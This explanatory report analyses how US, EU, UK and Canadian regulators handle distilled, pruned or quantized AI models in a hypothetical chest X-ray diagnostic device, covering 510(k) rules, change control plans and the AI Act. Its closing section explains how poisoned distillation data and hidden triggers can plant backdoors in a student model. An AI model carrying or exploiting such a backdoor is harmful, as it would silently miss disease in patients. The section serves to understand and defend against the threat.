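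Under the guidance, a manufacturer also has to compare each new version with the device in its most recent 510(k) clearance, however many unsubmitted versions have come since. If it distills, prunes and quantizes in turn and each step lowers sensitivity by 3 points, as in the earlier example, it has to consider the whole 9-point loss. Once the cumulative effect could be significant, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k), which should also describe the earlier changes that FDA has not seen.

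This makes it harder for losses to build up unnoticed, but it does not set a permanent minimum for performance. If FDA clears a version that is less sensitive than the parent, that version becomes the baseline for the next change. After that, FDA or the manufacturer would have to choose to compare new versions with the parent.

### The rule for devices with premarket approval

The 2017 guidance does not apply to Class III devices, which need premarket approval. Under section 814.39 of FDA's device regulations, a manufacturer generally needs approval of a supplement before it makes a change that affects the safety or effectiveness of such a device. This test is broader than the one in the guidance because it omits the word "significantly." The regulation lists changes in performance or design specifications among those that require a supplement if they affect safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers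 can include changes that affect neither in a periodic report to FDA.

Both rules will probably require a new submission for a distilled student, because replacing the network that makes the diagnosis is hard to defend as a minor change. They are more likely to differ for an 8-bit copy. A manufacturer might reasonably decide that changing the answer on a handful of films in 10,000 is not significant under the 510(k) rule, but it would have more trouble showing that those changes have no effect at all on safety or effectiveness, which is the test under the other rule. An authorized change control plan can remove the need for a separate submission under either rule.

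### What a hospital can find out

A hospital may have no way to tell whether its software uses a distilled model. If the manufacturer decides that it does not need a new 510(k), it keeps the explanation in its own records, which FDA investigators can request but which are not published. The product's name and clearance number could therefore stay the same after a different network begins analyzing the images.

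A new 510(k) puts more information on the public record, but not necessarily enough to show how the developer made the model. The summary that FDA makes public has to describe the device, compare its technology with the predicate's and discuss the tests behind the claim of equivalence. The regulation does not specifically require the summary to include whether the developer trained the network with a parent. A manufacturer could truthfully describe a "convolutional neural network" and give its sensitivity without revealing whether it was a student, a pruned parent or a small network trained from labels alone.

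According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA compiles its public list of AI devices from publicly available information, so the list cannot be relied on to identify distilled devices if the summaries do not. If neither mentions distillation, that is not evidence that the manufacturer did not use it.

To find out whether the published test results came from the model on sale, a hospital will probably have to ask the manufacturer which version was tested and whether it has the same weights and number format as the one being sold. If either differs, the hospital can ask for test results from the version it would use.

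### The unfinished lifecycle guidance

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, often called the lifecycle guidance, would help with some of this. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version only on FDA's B-list, the lower-priority of two lists. MedTech Dive reported that FDA could finish the B-list documents "depending on resources". In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who directs FDA's device center, said that the center planned to issue the final version, but MedTech Dive's account of the speech gives no date for it. Her comment that the audience should look for something toward the end of the year was about generative AI.

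The document was still a draft in July. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include AI guidance. Even a final version might not change the decision about whether to file. FDA says the draft recommends what to include in a submission and how to manage a device over its lifetime, so it would mainly affect the evidence submitted for a student. The 2017 guidance would presumably still govern whether a student that replaces a cleared parent needs a new 510(k).

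### Changes to an underlying foundation model

In August 2026, FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on which it asked for public comments by October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not change FDA policy. It concerns models that generate content such as text or images, so it would cover software that drafts radiology reports, if that software is a medical device, but not a product that only scores X-rays for a few abnormalities. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two report-drafting products for chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both received FDA's breakthrough designation in 2026, which can speed up development and review but is not an authorization.

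FDA's paper is the closest the agency has come to discussing whether evidence about a large general model can count for a device built from it. The approach FDA is considering would mostly not count such evidence. It would evaluate the final device as users would encounter it, and "not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The law firm WSGR concludes that benchmark results for a foundation model are unlikely to establish the competence of a device that uses it, since prompts, safeguards and the user interface also affect performance. FDA's reasoning does not mention distillation, but it applies at least as strongly to a distilled model, because that model does not contain the one that produced the results.

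FDA suggests a limited way to reuse information about a foundation model. The model's developer could voluntarily place confidential details in a "master file" at FDA, including known failures and results for patient subgroups. A device company could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that the device company would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. A company that distilled another firm's model could perhaps use such a file to explain where its student came from and which weaknesses to look for, but not as a substitute for testing the student.

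The paper divides changes after authorization into updates by the device company, continuing evolution of the model itself, and updates by an outside foundation-model developer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for handling changes range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. FDA has not decided which changes would get which treatment. One idea is to use the device's original test results as a baseline and rerun the tests after a change. For a student model, this would mean testing it for the same abilities as the parent, which is much better than checking only whether the two agree.

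The manufacturer's control over changes to the device depends largely on how it uses the foundation model. If it distills the model into a student and ships the student with fixed weights, the device changes only when the manufacturer releases a new student, even if the foundation model is updated. But if the product sends each film to an outside company's model, that company could replace the model with a quantized or distilled version to save money. The authorized device would then be running a compressed model that the manufacturer didn't choose and might not know about.

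FDA asked for comments on how manufacturers should detect such changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract could require the model's developer to give notice before any change and to keep the old version available. Innolitics, the consultancy that published *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), had proposed a technical check in 2024: repeating a fixed performance test every night. That would probably catch a careless 4-bit conversion, but it could easily miss an otherwise good distilled model that fails only on findings too rare to be in the test.

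Formal rules may take some time. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the key guidance documents followed years later. Until formal rules are in place, FDA will have to decide individual cases under the existing rules, including the 2017 guidance.

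## Planning a compression in advance under a change control plan

A manufacturer that expects to compress its model can ask FDA to authorize the change in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The plan lists future changes to the device and the tests each must pass, and FDA reviews it along with the device. If the manufacturer later makes a listed change and follows the plan, it can release the new version without another submission.

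Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Predetermined change control plans for devices*. If a device has premarket approval, its manufacturer doesn't need to file a supplement for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. A parallel provision removes the need for a new 510(k) when a change to a 510(k)-cleared device is consistent with its plan. The device must be safe and effective without the planned change, so a manufacturer can't use a plan to get an inadequate parent model authorized on the promise of a better student model. A device cleared through 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the change.

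FDA can authorize a plan only as part of a decision on a device. If the maker of the hypothetical chest X-ray product already sells the parent without a plan, it would need a new submission to add one, and might as well submit the student instead. A plan is therefore most useful to a manufacturer that considers compression before the parent is cleared, or that expects to release several compressed versions. Proposing a plan is optional and probably does not put the parent's clearance at much risk, because if problems with the plan remain unresolved, FDA may authorize the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

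Under a plan, FDA still expects the manufacturer to produce the information it would otherwise have submitted, and to keep that information in its own records. In effect, FDA approves the test for a student model that may not exist yet, and may not see the results before hospitals start using the model.

FDA issued its guidance on change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it on August 18, 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens describes the same three components in the 2025 edition. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the new edition has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, like the first edition. The detailed recommendations and examples below come from the December 2024 text, so a manufacturer should check them against the current one.

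### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes and the reason for each. FDA recommends a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also asks how often updates will come and whether every site will get the same version.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data, retraining, performance tests with pass marks set in advance, and the procedure for updating devices in use.

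The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. A manufacturer that plans to distill a model and then quantize it would have to assess both steps and their combined effect. If it only wants to make an 8-bit copy and concludes that this doesn't need a new submission, it doesn't need a plan, because plans are for changes that would otherwise require a submission.

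### Whether a plan can include compression

FDA lists three types of change that may be suitable for a change control plan. The first is better performance from retraining on new data. The second is a change in the device's inputs or compatibility, including different hardware. The third is certain changes in use, such as authorization for a particular group of patients within the population already covered. FDA does not mention distillation, pruning or quantization, but it says the list is not complete.

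Compressing a model by distillation so that it runs on ordinary workstations replaces it with a student. This most resembles a hardware change, but moving software to new hardware can leave the model as it was. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a company sells software that analyzes skin lesions in images from one specific camera, and its plan allows for other devices, including smartphones and tablets, whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The company adds two smartphones without a new submission after showing that performance on them is statistically equivalent to the baseline. It would need a new submission to use a thermographic camera, which the plan did not include, or to offer the software directly to patients.

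FDA does not say that the company shrank the model to fit the phones. A manufacturer that had to shrink its model could not safely rely on a plan that mentioned only new phones. The plan should also describe the smaller model as a change.

FDA's advice on retraining is more encouraging. FDA asks manufacturers to justify each specific change to a network's architecture, such as the number of layers, so it seems to expect that some plans will involve new architectures, although its reviewers decide whether a particular change is suitable. It also lists the loss function among the things retraining might alter. Distillation usually changes both the architecture and the loss function. A plan that promised only "a smaller model" would probably be too vague, but reviewers could assess one that gave the student's design, a range of sizes and the distillation method.

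### Whether a small loss of accuracy is acceptable

FDA says suitable changes include those "intended to maintain or improve the safety or effectiveness of the device". A student model may not meet this condition if its plan allows sensitivity to fall by a few points.

Two of FDA's examples suggest that a change control plan can cover a compression. In one, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The retrained model meets both goals and needs no new submission. FDA does not specify the margin.

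The other example is closer to compression because the change makes the software faster. An imaging system highlights possible cancers in real time, and its plan allows faster detection if sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. The retrained software processes images 20 percent faster with statistically equivalent performance, so the manufacturer can release it. In FDA's 2017 guidance, a laboratory analyzer that became 20 percent faster by shortening a chemical reaction needed a new 510(k). The imaging company doesn't need one because FDA has already reviewed the planned change and the test for it.

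But in both examples, the change plausibly helps patients. Fewer false alarms make it easier for nurses to take the real ones seriously, and faster highlighting is useful when a clinician is looking at live images. By contrast, a radiologist gains little from getting a chest X-ray result a second sooner. The manufacturer has a better argument if some hospitals can't run the parent. A student that finds 88 percent of collapsed lungs may be much better for those hospitals than no software, though it could be worse for a hospital that already runs the parent, which finds 90 percent.

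FDA allows a plan to specify different versions for different sites, so the manufacturer could restrict the student to workstations that cannot run the parent, which would make the benefit easier to defend. Any finite test needs some margin for chance, even if the student is as good as the parent, but a manufacturer that expects to lose 4 points and sets a 5-point margin to allow for the loss is asking FDA to accept a worse device for the sake of wider access. FDA might agree, but its examples do not show whether it would.

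### The tests a new version must pass

FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. For the first compressed version, both are the parent model. From the second onward they differ, and the comparison with the original keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed. The manufacturer should also test any specification that the change might affect, including those it did not mean to change.

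These comparisons require sequestered test data, and FDA expects manufacturers to collect new data for planned changes. It asks how they will control any reuse of test data. It also asks which high-risk patient groups and imaging protocols they will test separately, which difficult cases they will include, and how they will keep a gain in sensitivity from lowering specificity too much.

FDA also asks whether the errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. This question is especially relevant to distillation, because the errors will probably be correlated if the parent helped label the test films. To answer honestly, a manufacturer would have to either keep the parent out of the labeling or disclose its role.

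The plan should require the manufacturer to record any test failure it can't resolve and not release that version. FDA allows a repeat test if the manufacturer finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. The manufacturer might be allowed to repeat a test that failed because of corrupted image files, but not one that failed because the student model missed too many collapsed lungs.

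### Departing from the plan

In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan includes the retraining, but the company can't use the reference standard it had specified and substitutes a different one, so it needs a new submission.

The same reasoning would apply to a manufacturer that promised to score its student against a panel of radiologists but scored it against the parent instead to save time. Even if the student and parent agreed closely, the manufacturer would not have followed the plan. FDA does not discuss this case, but replacing the patient's true condition with another model's answers seems a larger departure than the one in its example.

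According to FDA, departing from an authorized plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for a product that a company may not sell in interstate commerce. FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer that thinks its departure is insignificant can discuss it with FDA's reviewers first. It can also abandon a planned change or file a new submission for it.

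A student released under a plan can become a predicate for other devices only after FDA clears it in a later 510(k). Until then, a company that names the product as its predicate must compare its device with the version FDA authorized before any planned changes, which here is the parent. In the later review, FDA wants to know how the current device performs but does not intend to reconsider whether changes made under the plan were adequate, so the pass marks in the original plan are especially important.

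### An illustrative plan for the chest X-ray student

The following plan is an invented example, and FDA has not endorsed its numbers. The manufacturer writes it while preparing the parent's 510(k) and wants to release a distilled student first, then an 8-bit copy of that student. The figures cover only collapsed lungs, which the parent detects with 90 percent sensitivity and 92 percent specificity. A real plan would also need limits for nodules and every other finding.

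| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer commits to |
|---|---|
| Changes | A student with 25 to 35 million weights and a named architecture, then an 8-bit copy; same findings, users and display |
| Reason | To run on listed workstations that have no graphics processor |
| Training data | 200,000 films from three hospitals, with no patients from the test set |
| Test data | New films from five other hospitals: 520 with a collapsed lung and 1,500 without |
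| Reference standard | Three radiologists, with CT where available, who see neither model's output |
| Sensitivity | At least 87 percent; loss below 5 points against the parent and 3 against the last version |
| Specificity | At least 90 percent; loss below 3 points against each |
| Subgroups | At least 100 collapsed lungs in each; measured loss in sensitivity of no more than 5 points |
| Failure | Record the result and do not release the version |

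As calculated earlier, a student that is truly 2 points less sensitive than the parent has about an 80 percent chance of passing the 5-point comparison on 520 films with a collapsed lung. The minimum of 87 percent is harder to meet. A student with a true sensitivity of 88 percent would fall below it by chance about one time in four, so the manufacturer has good reason to aim for a student whose sensitivity is closer to the parent's.

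The subgroups would include women, men, patients over 75, bedside films, small collapses and each major brand of X-ray machine. A subgroup with 100 diseased cases is too small to prove that the student is nearly as good as the parent there. But if the student were really 10 points worse, it would fail the subgroup rule roughly nine times in ten.

Suppose the manufacturer builds both compressed versions before anyone opens the test set, then scores all three models on the same films. The parent detects 468 of the 520 collapsed lungs, the student 460 and the 8-bit copy 453. The largest plausible loss in the table is the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the films on which the two models in each pair give different results.

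| Comparison | Measured loss | Largest plausible loss | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with parent | 1.5 points | 3.7 points | 5 points | Pass |
| 8-bit copy with student | 1.3 points | 2.5 points | 3 points | Pass |
| 8-bit copy with parent | 2.9 points | 5.2 points | 5 points | Fail |

The manufacturer can release the student if it also passes the other tests, but it cannot release the 8-bit copy, which fails the sensitivity comparison with the original device. The copy meets the other sensitivity requirements for the full test set, since its sensitivity of 87.1 percent is just above the minimum and acceptably close to the student's.

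The manufacturer can still use a parent-only check to find problems before the labeled test. If the models disagreed unusually often on films from one type of X-ray machine, radiologists could review those films and engineers could look for a fault. A high agreement rate would not count toward passing.

FDA also asks whether testing on an image database is enough or whether people need to use the changed device. Extra false marks could change how radiologists respond, so the plan could limit their number and require a new reader study if the student exceeds the limit. FDA asks about controls against malicious changes to the data as well, which matter here because the student learns from so many films.

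Rolling back a compressed model is unusually awkward. FDA asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. The parent is the natural choice, but these workstations can't run it, which is why the student was made. If radiologists begin reporting missed collapses, the hospital may have to switch the software off or, if its privacy rules allow, send films to a server that runs the parent. The plan should specify which option the hospital would use and how many missed cases would trigger it. After the first release, an earlier student could be the fallback for a later one.

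### Plans that FDA has authorized

Most manufacturers of AI devices do not use change control plans, according to a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*, reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues call this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Brendan O'Leary, a former FDA official, had earlier found roughly three dozen authorizations with plans in FDA's public databases, according to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*. His count, apparently from August 2024, showed that the number had risen sharply that year, mainly in fields with many AI devices, such as cardiovascular medicine.

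At least one company has used a change control plan to update a diagnostic model. Fibresolve helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and FDA authorized its plan along with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the developers retrained the model and tested it on a locked set with no patients from the training data. The updated model had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and be non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups. A student model would need similar tests, but the paper describes the update as retraining, so it is not evidence that FDA has accepted a plan for compression.

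It is unclear whether any authorized plan covers a compressed model. The public summaries of devices with plans are the best place to look, because FDA recommends that these summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance each change must achieve. FDA also recommends that manufacturers state in the labeling that a device has a plan and, where appropriate, describe the changes made and the current performance. A hospital might therefore learn more about a compressed model released under a plan than about one that replaced its parent without a submission.

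These plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on a European proposal to adopt such plans, says that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative AI devices. Compression should be easier to foresee than most changes, because a company that trains a model with 300 million weights can usually tell before it applies that some of its customers' computers will not run it.

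## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada treat such changes

The main device rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada do not name distillation, pruning or quantization. A manufacturer that wants to replace a parent model with a student has to apply general provisions on software changes, as it does in the United States. The systems differ more in who decides. In Canada the national regulator may decide, in the EU a private organization usually does, and in Britain the manufacturer sometimes decides alone.

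If the manufacturer of the hypothetical chest X-ray product has never sold the parent model, the student is a new device in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada. The case is harder if the student replaces a parent already on sale.

### How a notified body certifies a device

The EU has no central agency that authorizes ordinary medical devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must generally hire a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated to assess devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the regulation, counted 51 of them. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE marking on the device and sell it throughout the Union.

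The regulation sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from low to high risk. The chest X-ray product would probably be in Class IIa or IIb, because radiologists use its output to make diagnoses and a missed collapsed lung can do serious harm. For these classes, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system but reads the full technical file only for a sample of devices. If the manufacturer sold both the parent and the student, the notified body might sample the parent's file and not open the student's for years. The manufacturer would still need evidence that the student performs as claimed, but it may be that nobody outside the company would check it.

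The regulation allows the parent's clinical evidence to count for the student in one way. A manufacturer may rely on clinical data from an "equivalent" device if the two are so similar that there would be no clinically significant difference in safety or performance. The manufacturer must compare the devices' software algorithms, among other features. Under EU guidance, this comparison covers what an algorithm does and how well it performs clinically, not its code, so a student could qualify without sharing any weights with its parent.

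But the manufacturer has to show that there is no clinically significant difference, and a high agreement rate does not show this. In the earlier example, sensitivity could fall by 40 points even with 98 percent agreement. Scoring both models against the reference standard would be much better evidence, and a manufacturer that had done so would have little need to rely on the parent's results. A rival that distilled the product by running films through it would also have trouble meeting the regulation's requirement for sufficient access to the other device's data.

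### Which changes need the notified body's approval

For a Class III device, the manufacturer needs approval before making a change that "could affect the safety and performance of the device" or its conditions of use. As in the US rule for devices with premarket approval, the effect need not be significant.

The rules for Classes IIa and IIb are less direct. The manufacturer must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices the certificate covers. The regulation also requires notified bodies to have procedures and contracts for handling changes to an approved design or intended purpose, including a way to judge a change's significance. Two companies with identical student models could therefore face somewhat different reporting rules if they hired different notified bodies. Any contract would very likely require a manufacturer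 to report replacing the network that makes the diagnosis, but contracts may well differ on whether it must report switching to an 8-bit copy.

The regulation's labeling rules are more specific about software. Every device has a unique identifier, and software needs a new one if a modification changes its original performance, its safety or the interpretation of data. The regulation gives new or modified algorithms and new architectures as examples. A distilled student would almost certainly need a new identifier, while a minor revision for operating efficiency would need only a new version number. A European hospital that sees a new identifier can therefore ask the manufacturer why it changed, but an American hospital may not have that clue.

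### MDCG 2020-3 and older devices

The most detailed EU examples of software changes come from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators that the Commission chairs. Its *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (MDCG 2020-3, 2023) is nonbinding and covers only "legacy devices", which have certificates or declarations under the directives that preceded the current regulation. These devices may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, as long as the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or intended purpose. After such a change, a device needs certification under the current regulation.

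Suppose the parent is a legacy device that has been on sale since 2020. MDCG counts a new architecture, or a major modification of the existing one, as a significant change. It also counts an algorithm change that affects how the device operates or is controlled and may alter the diagnosis. A student with a new design probably fits both descriptions, although MDCG does not say whether "architecture" includes the layout of a neural network. The manufacturer could argue that compression makes the model faster, and that MDCG lists "performance improvements intended to reduce latency" as not significant. That example applies only if the balance of risk and benefit does not get worse.

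The guidance is less consistent about an 8-bit copy. Its text treats only some algorithm changes as significant, but its flowchart gives the same result for any "change of an algorithm". The flowchart refers readers to the text for details, so a manufacturer could argue that the text's narrower wording applies. Even then, moving the product from a Linux server to Windows workstations might count as significant with the model unchanged, because MDCG gives a move from Linux to Windows as an example of a significant change.

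The manufacturer makes and records this assessment, though MDCG advises asking the notified body when in doubt. A manufacturer whose parent model already has a certificate under the current regulation can use these examples only as analogies, because the guidance excludes how notified bodies assess changes to an approved design.

### The AI Act's "substantial modification"

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires a new conformity assessment (the check before sale) after any "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a political agreement in May 2026 settled doubts about whether devices belong in this category.

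The EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. Those requirements include data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, including resistance to data poisoning. Replacing the parent with a student does not alter the intended purpose, so whether it counts depends on what "affects" means. On a strict reading, any change that could lower accuracy is enough, while on a looser one the student would have to fall short of a requirement that the parent met. The act's preamble supports the strict reading, because it refers to changes that may affect compliance and gives a change of software architecture as an example.

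A manufacturer can avoid the new assessment by including the planned student in the first one. King & Spalding note that the act exempts changes that the manufacturer determined in advance and had assessed at the start. The article containing this exemption refers to systems that continue to learn after sale, which a student with fixed weights does not do. The manufacturer would therefore do better to rely on the act's definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change planned in the first assessment, whether or not the system continues to learn. The Commission must write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the point.

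In MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers, MDCG (2025) and the EU's AI Board explain how the AI Act and EU device law apply together. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a guide to the document, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of its ordinary device assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't go through two procedures. But the manufacturer still has to assess each change under both laws, because a "substantial modification" under the AI Act is not automatically the same as a significant change under device law.

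The two tests could lead to different results for a student planned in advance. If the manufacturer described the student in the parent's original file and the notified body assessed the plan, replacing the parent with the student would probably not be a substantial modification under the AI Act. The device regulation has no matching exemption, so the manufacturer might still need the notified body's approval before releasing the student.

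### EU law in December 2026

These parts of the AI Act do not yet apply to devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the act, postponed them. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A European Parliament summary says that high-risk rules will apply to "stand-alone" systems from December 2, 2027 and to AI covered by product-safety laws from August 2, 2028. The later date applies to the chest X-ray product, even though it is software that runs on its own, because "stand-alone" refers to uses that the act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring.

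The act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its high-risk rules take effect, until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that replaced its parent model in July 2028 might therefore stay outside those rules, but making the same change two months later could bring its product under them for the first time.

Medical devices might also get separate treatment before then. Medical Device Network reported that Parliament voted on March 26, 2026 to move device law to another section of the act's annex, which would have kept most of the act's requirements from applying directly to devices. The final deal did not include this change, and MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the deal exempted industrial AI but not medical technology. Instead, the omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements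 where product law already gives equivalent protection.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device regulation would affect a student model more directly. It would require notified bodies to distinguish between changes that manufacturers need not report, changes they must report and changes that need approval first. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, supports a clearer distinction. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer could then make planned changes without telling the notified body beforehand, and the notified body would learn of them later from periodic summaries.

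The European clause that would introduce these plans does not list the tests they must contain, and would leave such matters to the manufacturer and the notified body. FDA's guidance, by contrast, recommends comparing a changed model with the original on new, labeled data. A lenient notified body could conceivably accept a plan that required only that the student model agree with its parent, although the manufacturer would still have a general duty to prove safety and performance. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) wants the law's preamble to say that manufacturers should maintain such plans for AI software that may change after assessment.

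The EU proposal to simplify medical device rules was still not law in early December 2026. In June, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported that member states broadly supported the proposal but needed more work to reach a common position. Several worried about the combined effect of so many simplifications. On December 3, Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Under that position, some device updates would no longer trigger a full new assessment, according to the Romanian outlet Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament expects to vote between December 14 and 17, and talks with the Council can begin after that.

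Manufacturers may not benefit immediately even if the proposal passes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that notified bodies would first have to update their procedures and their contracts with manufacturers. Until then, a manufacturer could ask its notified body to treat changes less strictly, but the old contract might still require approval for the student model.

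### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on directives that the EU has since replaced. Approved bodies have the role that notified bodies have in the EU, and a manufacturer must tell its approved body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or product range. For Class III devices, the manufacturer needs further approval for changes to the approved design that could affect conformity with the law.

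Much diagnostic software has fallen into Class I under these older rules, where the manufacturer declares that its own product complies and registers it with the national regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). If the chest X-ray product were in Class I, the manufacturer alone could decide that the student was acceptable, though it would need technical and clinical evidence to support its declaration. In 2022, the government said it planned to move more software into higher classes, which would give approved bodies a larger role.

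Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices for a transitional period, so a manufacturer could use the student model's EU certificate to sell it there. EU device law applies in Northern Ireland. The proposed revision of the EU regulation therefore also matters to the UK, and the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes the proposal.

In October 2023, the MHRA, Health Canada and the FDA jointly published five principles for change control plans. A plan should be limited to specific changes within the original intended use, proportionate to risk, based on evidence, transparent to users and suited to the device's whole life. The principles set no pass marks. Under the evidence principle, manufacturers should show that benefits outweigh risks. A comparison with the parent model could not show this by itself.

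These principles are mainly useful to a British manufacturer as a guide to what MHRA is likely to want in the file: a description of the student model, the tests it must pass and a way to tell users that the model has changed. They do not exempt the manufacturer from any step that the 2002 regulations require.

### Canada

Health Canada, the national regulator, licenses devices itself. It sorts them into Classes I to IV and requires a license for Class II and above. For Classes III and IV, the manufacturer must obtain an amended license before making a "significant change", which Canadian regulations define as one that could reasonably be expected to affect safety or effectiveness. The definition includes changes to a device's performance characteristics and software. As under the US rule, a change that could have such an effect counts even if the student passes its tests.

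Canada's rule for Class II devices is much narrower than its rule for Class III. A manufacturer needs a licence amendment for a new purpose or medical use, and for some administrative changes such as a new device name or identifier, but not for a significant design change alone. The same student model could therefore need Health Canada's approval in Class III but only the manufacturer's own validation and records in Class II.

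Canadian rules put a diagnostic device in Class III if a wrong reading could cause immediate danger. A large collapsed lung can kill within hours, which is a good reason to put the chest X-ray product in that class. The manufacturer could object, as it could under the US rules, that a radiologist still reads every film.

Health Canada has gone further than MHRA in putting change control plans into practice. Under its guidance on machine-learning devices, final since February 2025, manufacturers can include a plan in a license application. The plan has much the same three parts as an American one, and once Health Canada authorizes it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a further amendment. Health Canada also asks for test evidence and an explanation of the reference standard, so a protocol that scored the student only against its parent would be unlikely to meet the guidance.

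The table gives the likely answers when a distilled student model replaces a parent model already on sale and there is no authorized change control plan. These answers are inferences from general rules.

| Regime | New device, notifiable or documented? | Who decides | Would a parent-only check suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device regulation | Notifiable change, probably needing approval; silent on distillation | Notified body | Silent on such checks; very unlikely |
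| EU legacy device | Probably a significant change, so it needs full certification | Manufacturer, who can ask the notified body | Silent; would not show that the risk–benefit balance held |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Probably a substantial modification, unless planned in the first assessment | Notified body, within the device assessment | Silent; would not establish accuracy |
| Great Britain, Class I | Documented change | Manufacturer | Silent; the declaration needs clinical evidence |
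| Great Britain, higher classes | Notifiable if substantial; silent on distillation | Approved body | Silent; very unlikely |
| Canada, Class II | Documented change if the use, name and identifier stay the same | Manufacturer | Silent; the device must still be safe and effective |
| Canada, Classes III and IV | Significant change needing an amended license | Health Canada | Silent; very unlikely |

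## How poisoned data and hidden triggers reach a student model

The accuracy evidence that regulators ask for comes from ordinary patients' images. A model can do well on all of them and still contain a backdoor, a behavior someone has planted that appears only when an image carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. Suppose the student in the invented chest X-ray product had learned to report any film with a small white square in one corner as clear. It would find collapsed lungs as well as ever on films without the square but miss nearly all of them on films with it. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered images on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

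A student model can acquire a backdoor from poisoned distillation data (images that an attacker altered) even if its parent is clean. Relying on the parent's evidence therefore means assuming that the student picked up nothing the parent lacked. A student can also inherit a backdoor from its parent, and researchers have described parents whose backdoor shows up only in their students. Nearly all the distillation experiments used everyday photographs, so applying their results to X-rays is an inference.

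### Why a clean parent seemed to protect the student

In the classic attack, which does not involve distillation, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and labels them falsely. If enough films of collapsed lungs carry the white square and the label "clear", the network learns to associate the square with that label. In distillation, the student also learns from the parent's outputs. A clean parent has not learned this association, so it still detects a collapsed lung on those films, and its outputs push the student toward the correct answer.

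The distillation loss shows how strong this pull is. At a temperature of 1, the loss on a single film is lowest when the student's output is a weighted average of the label and the parent's output:

q = (1 − λ) · y + λ · p

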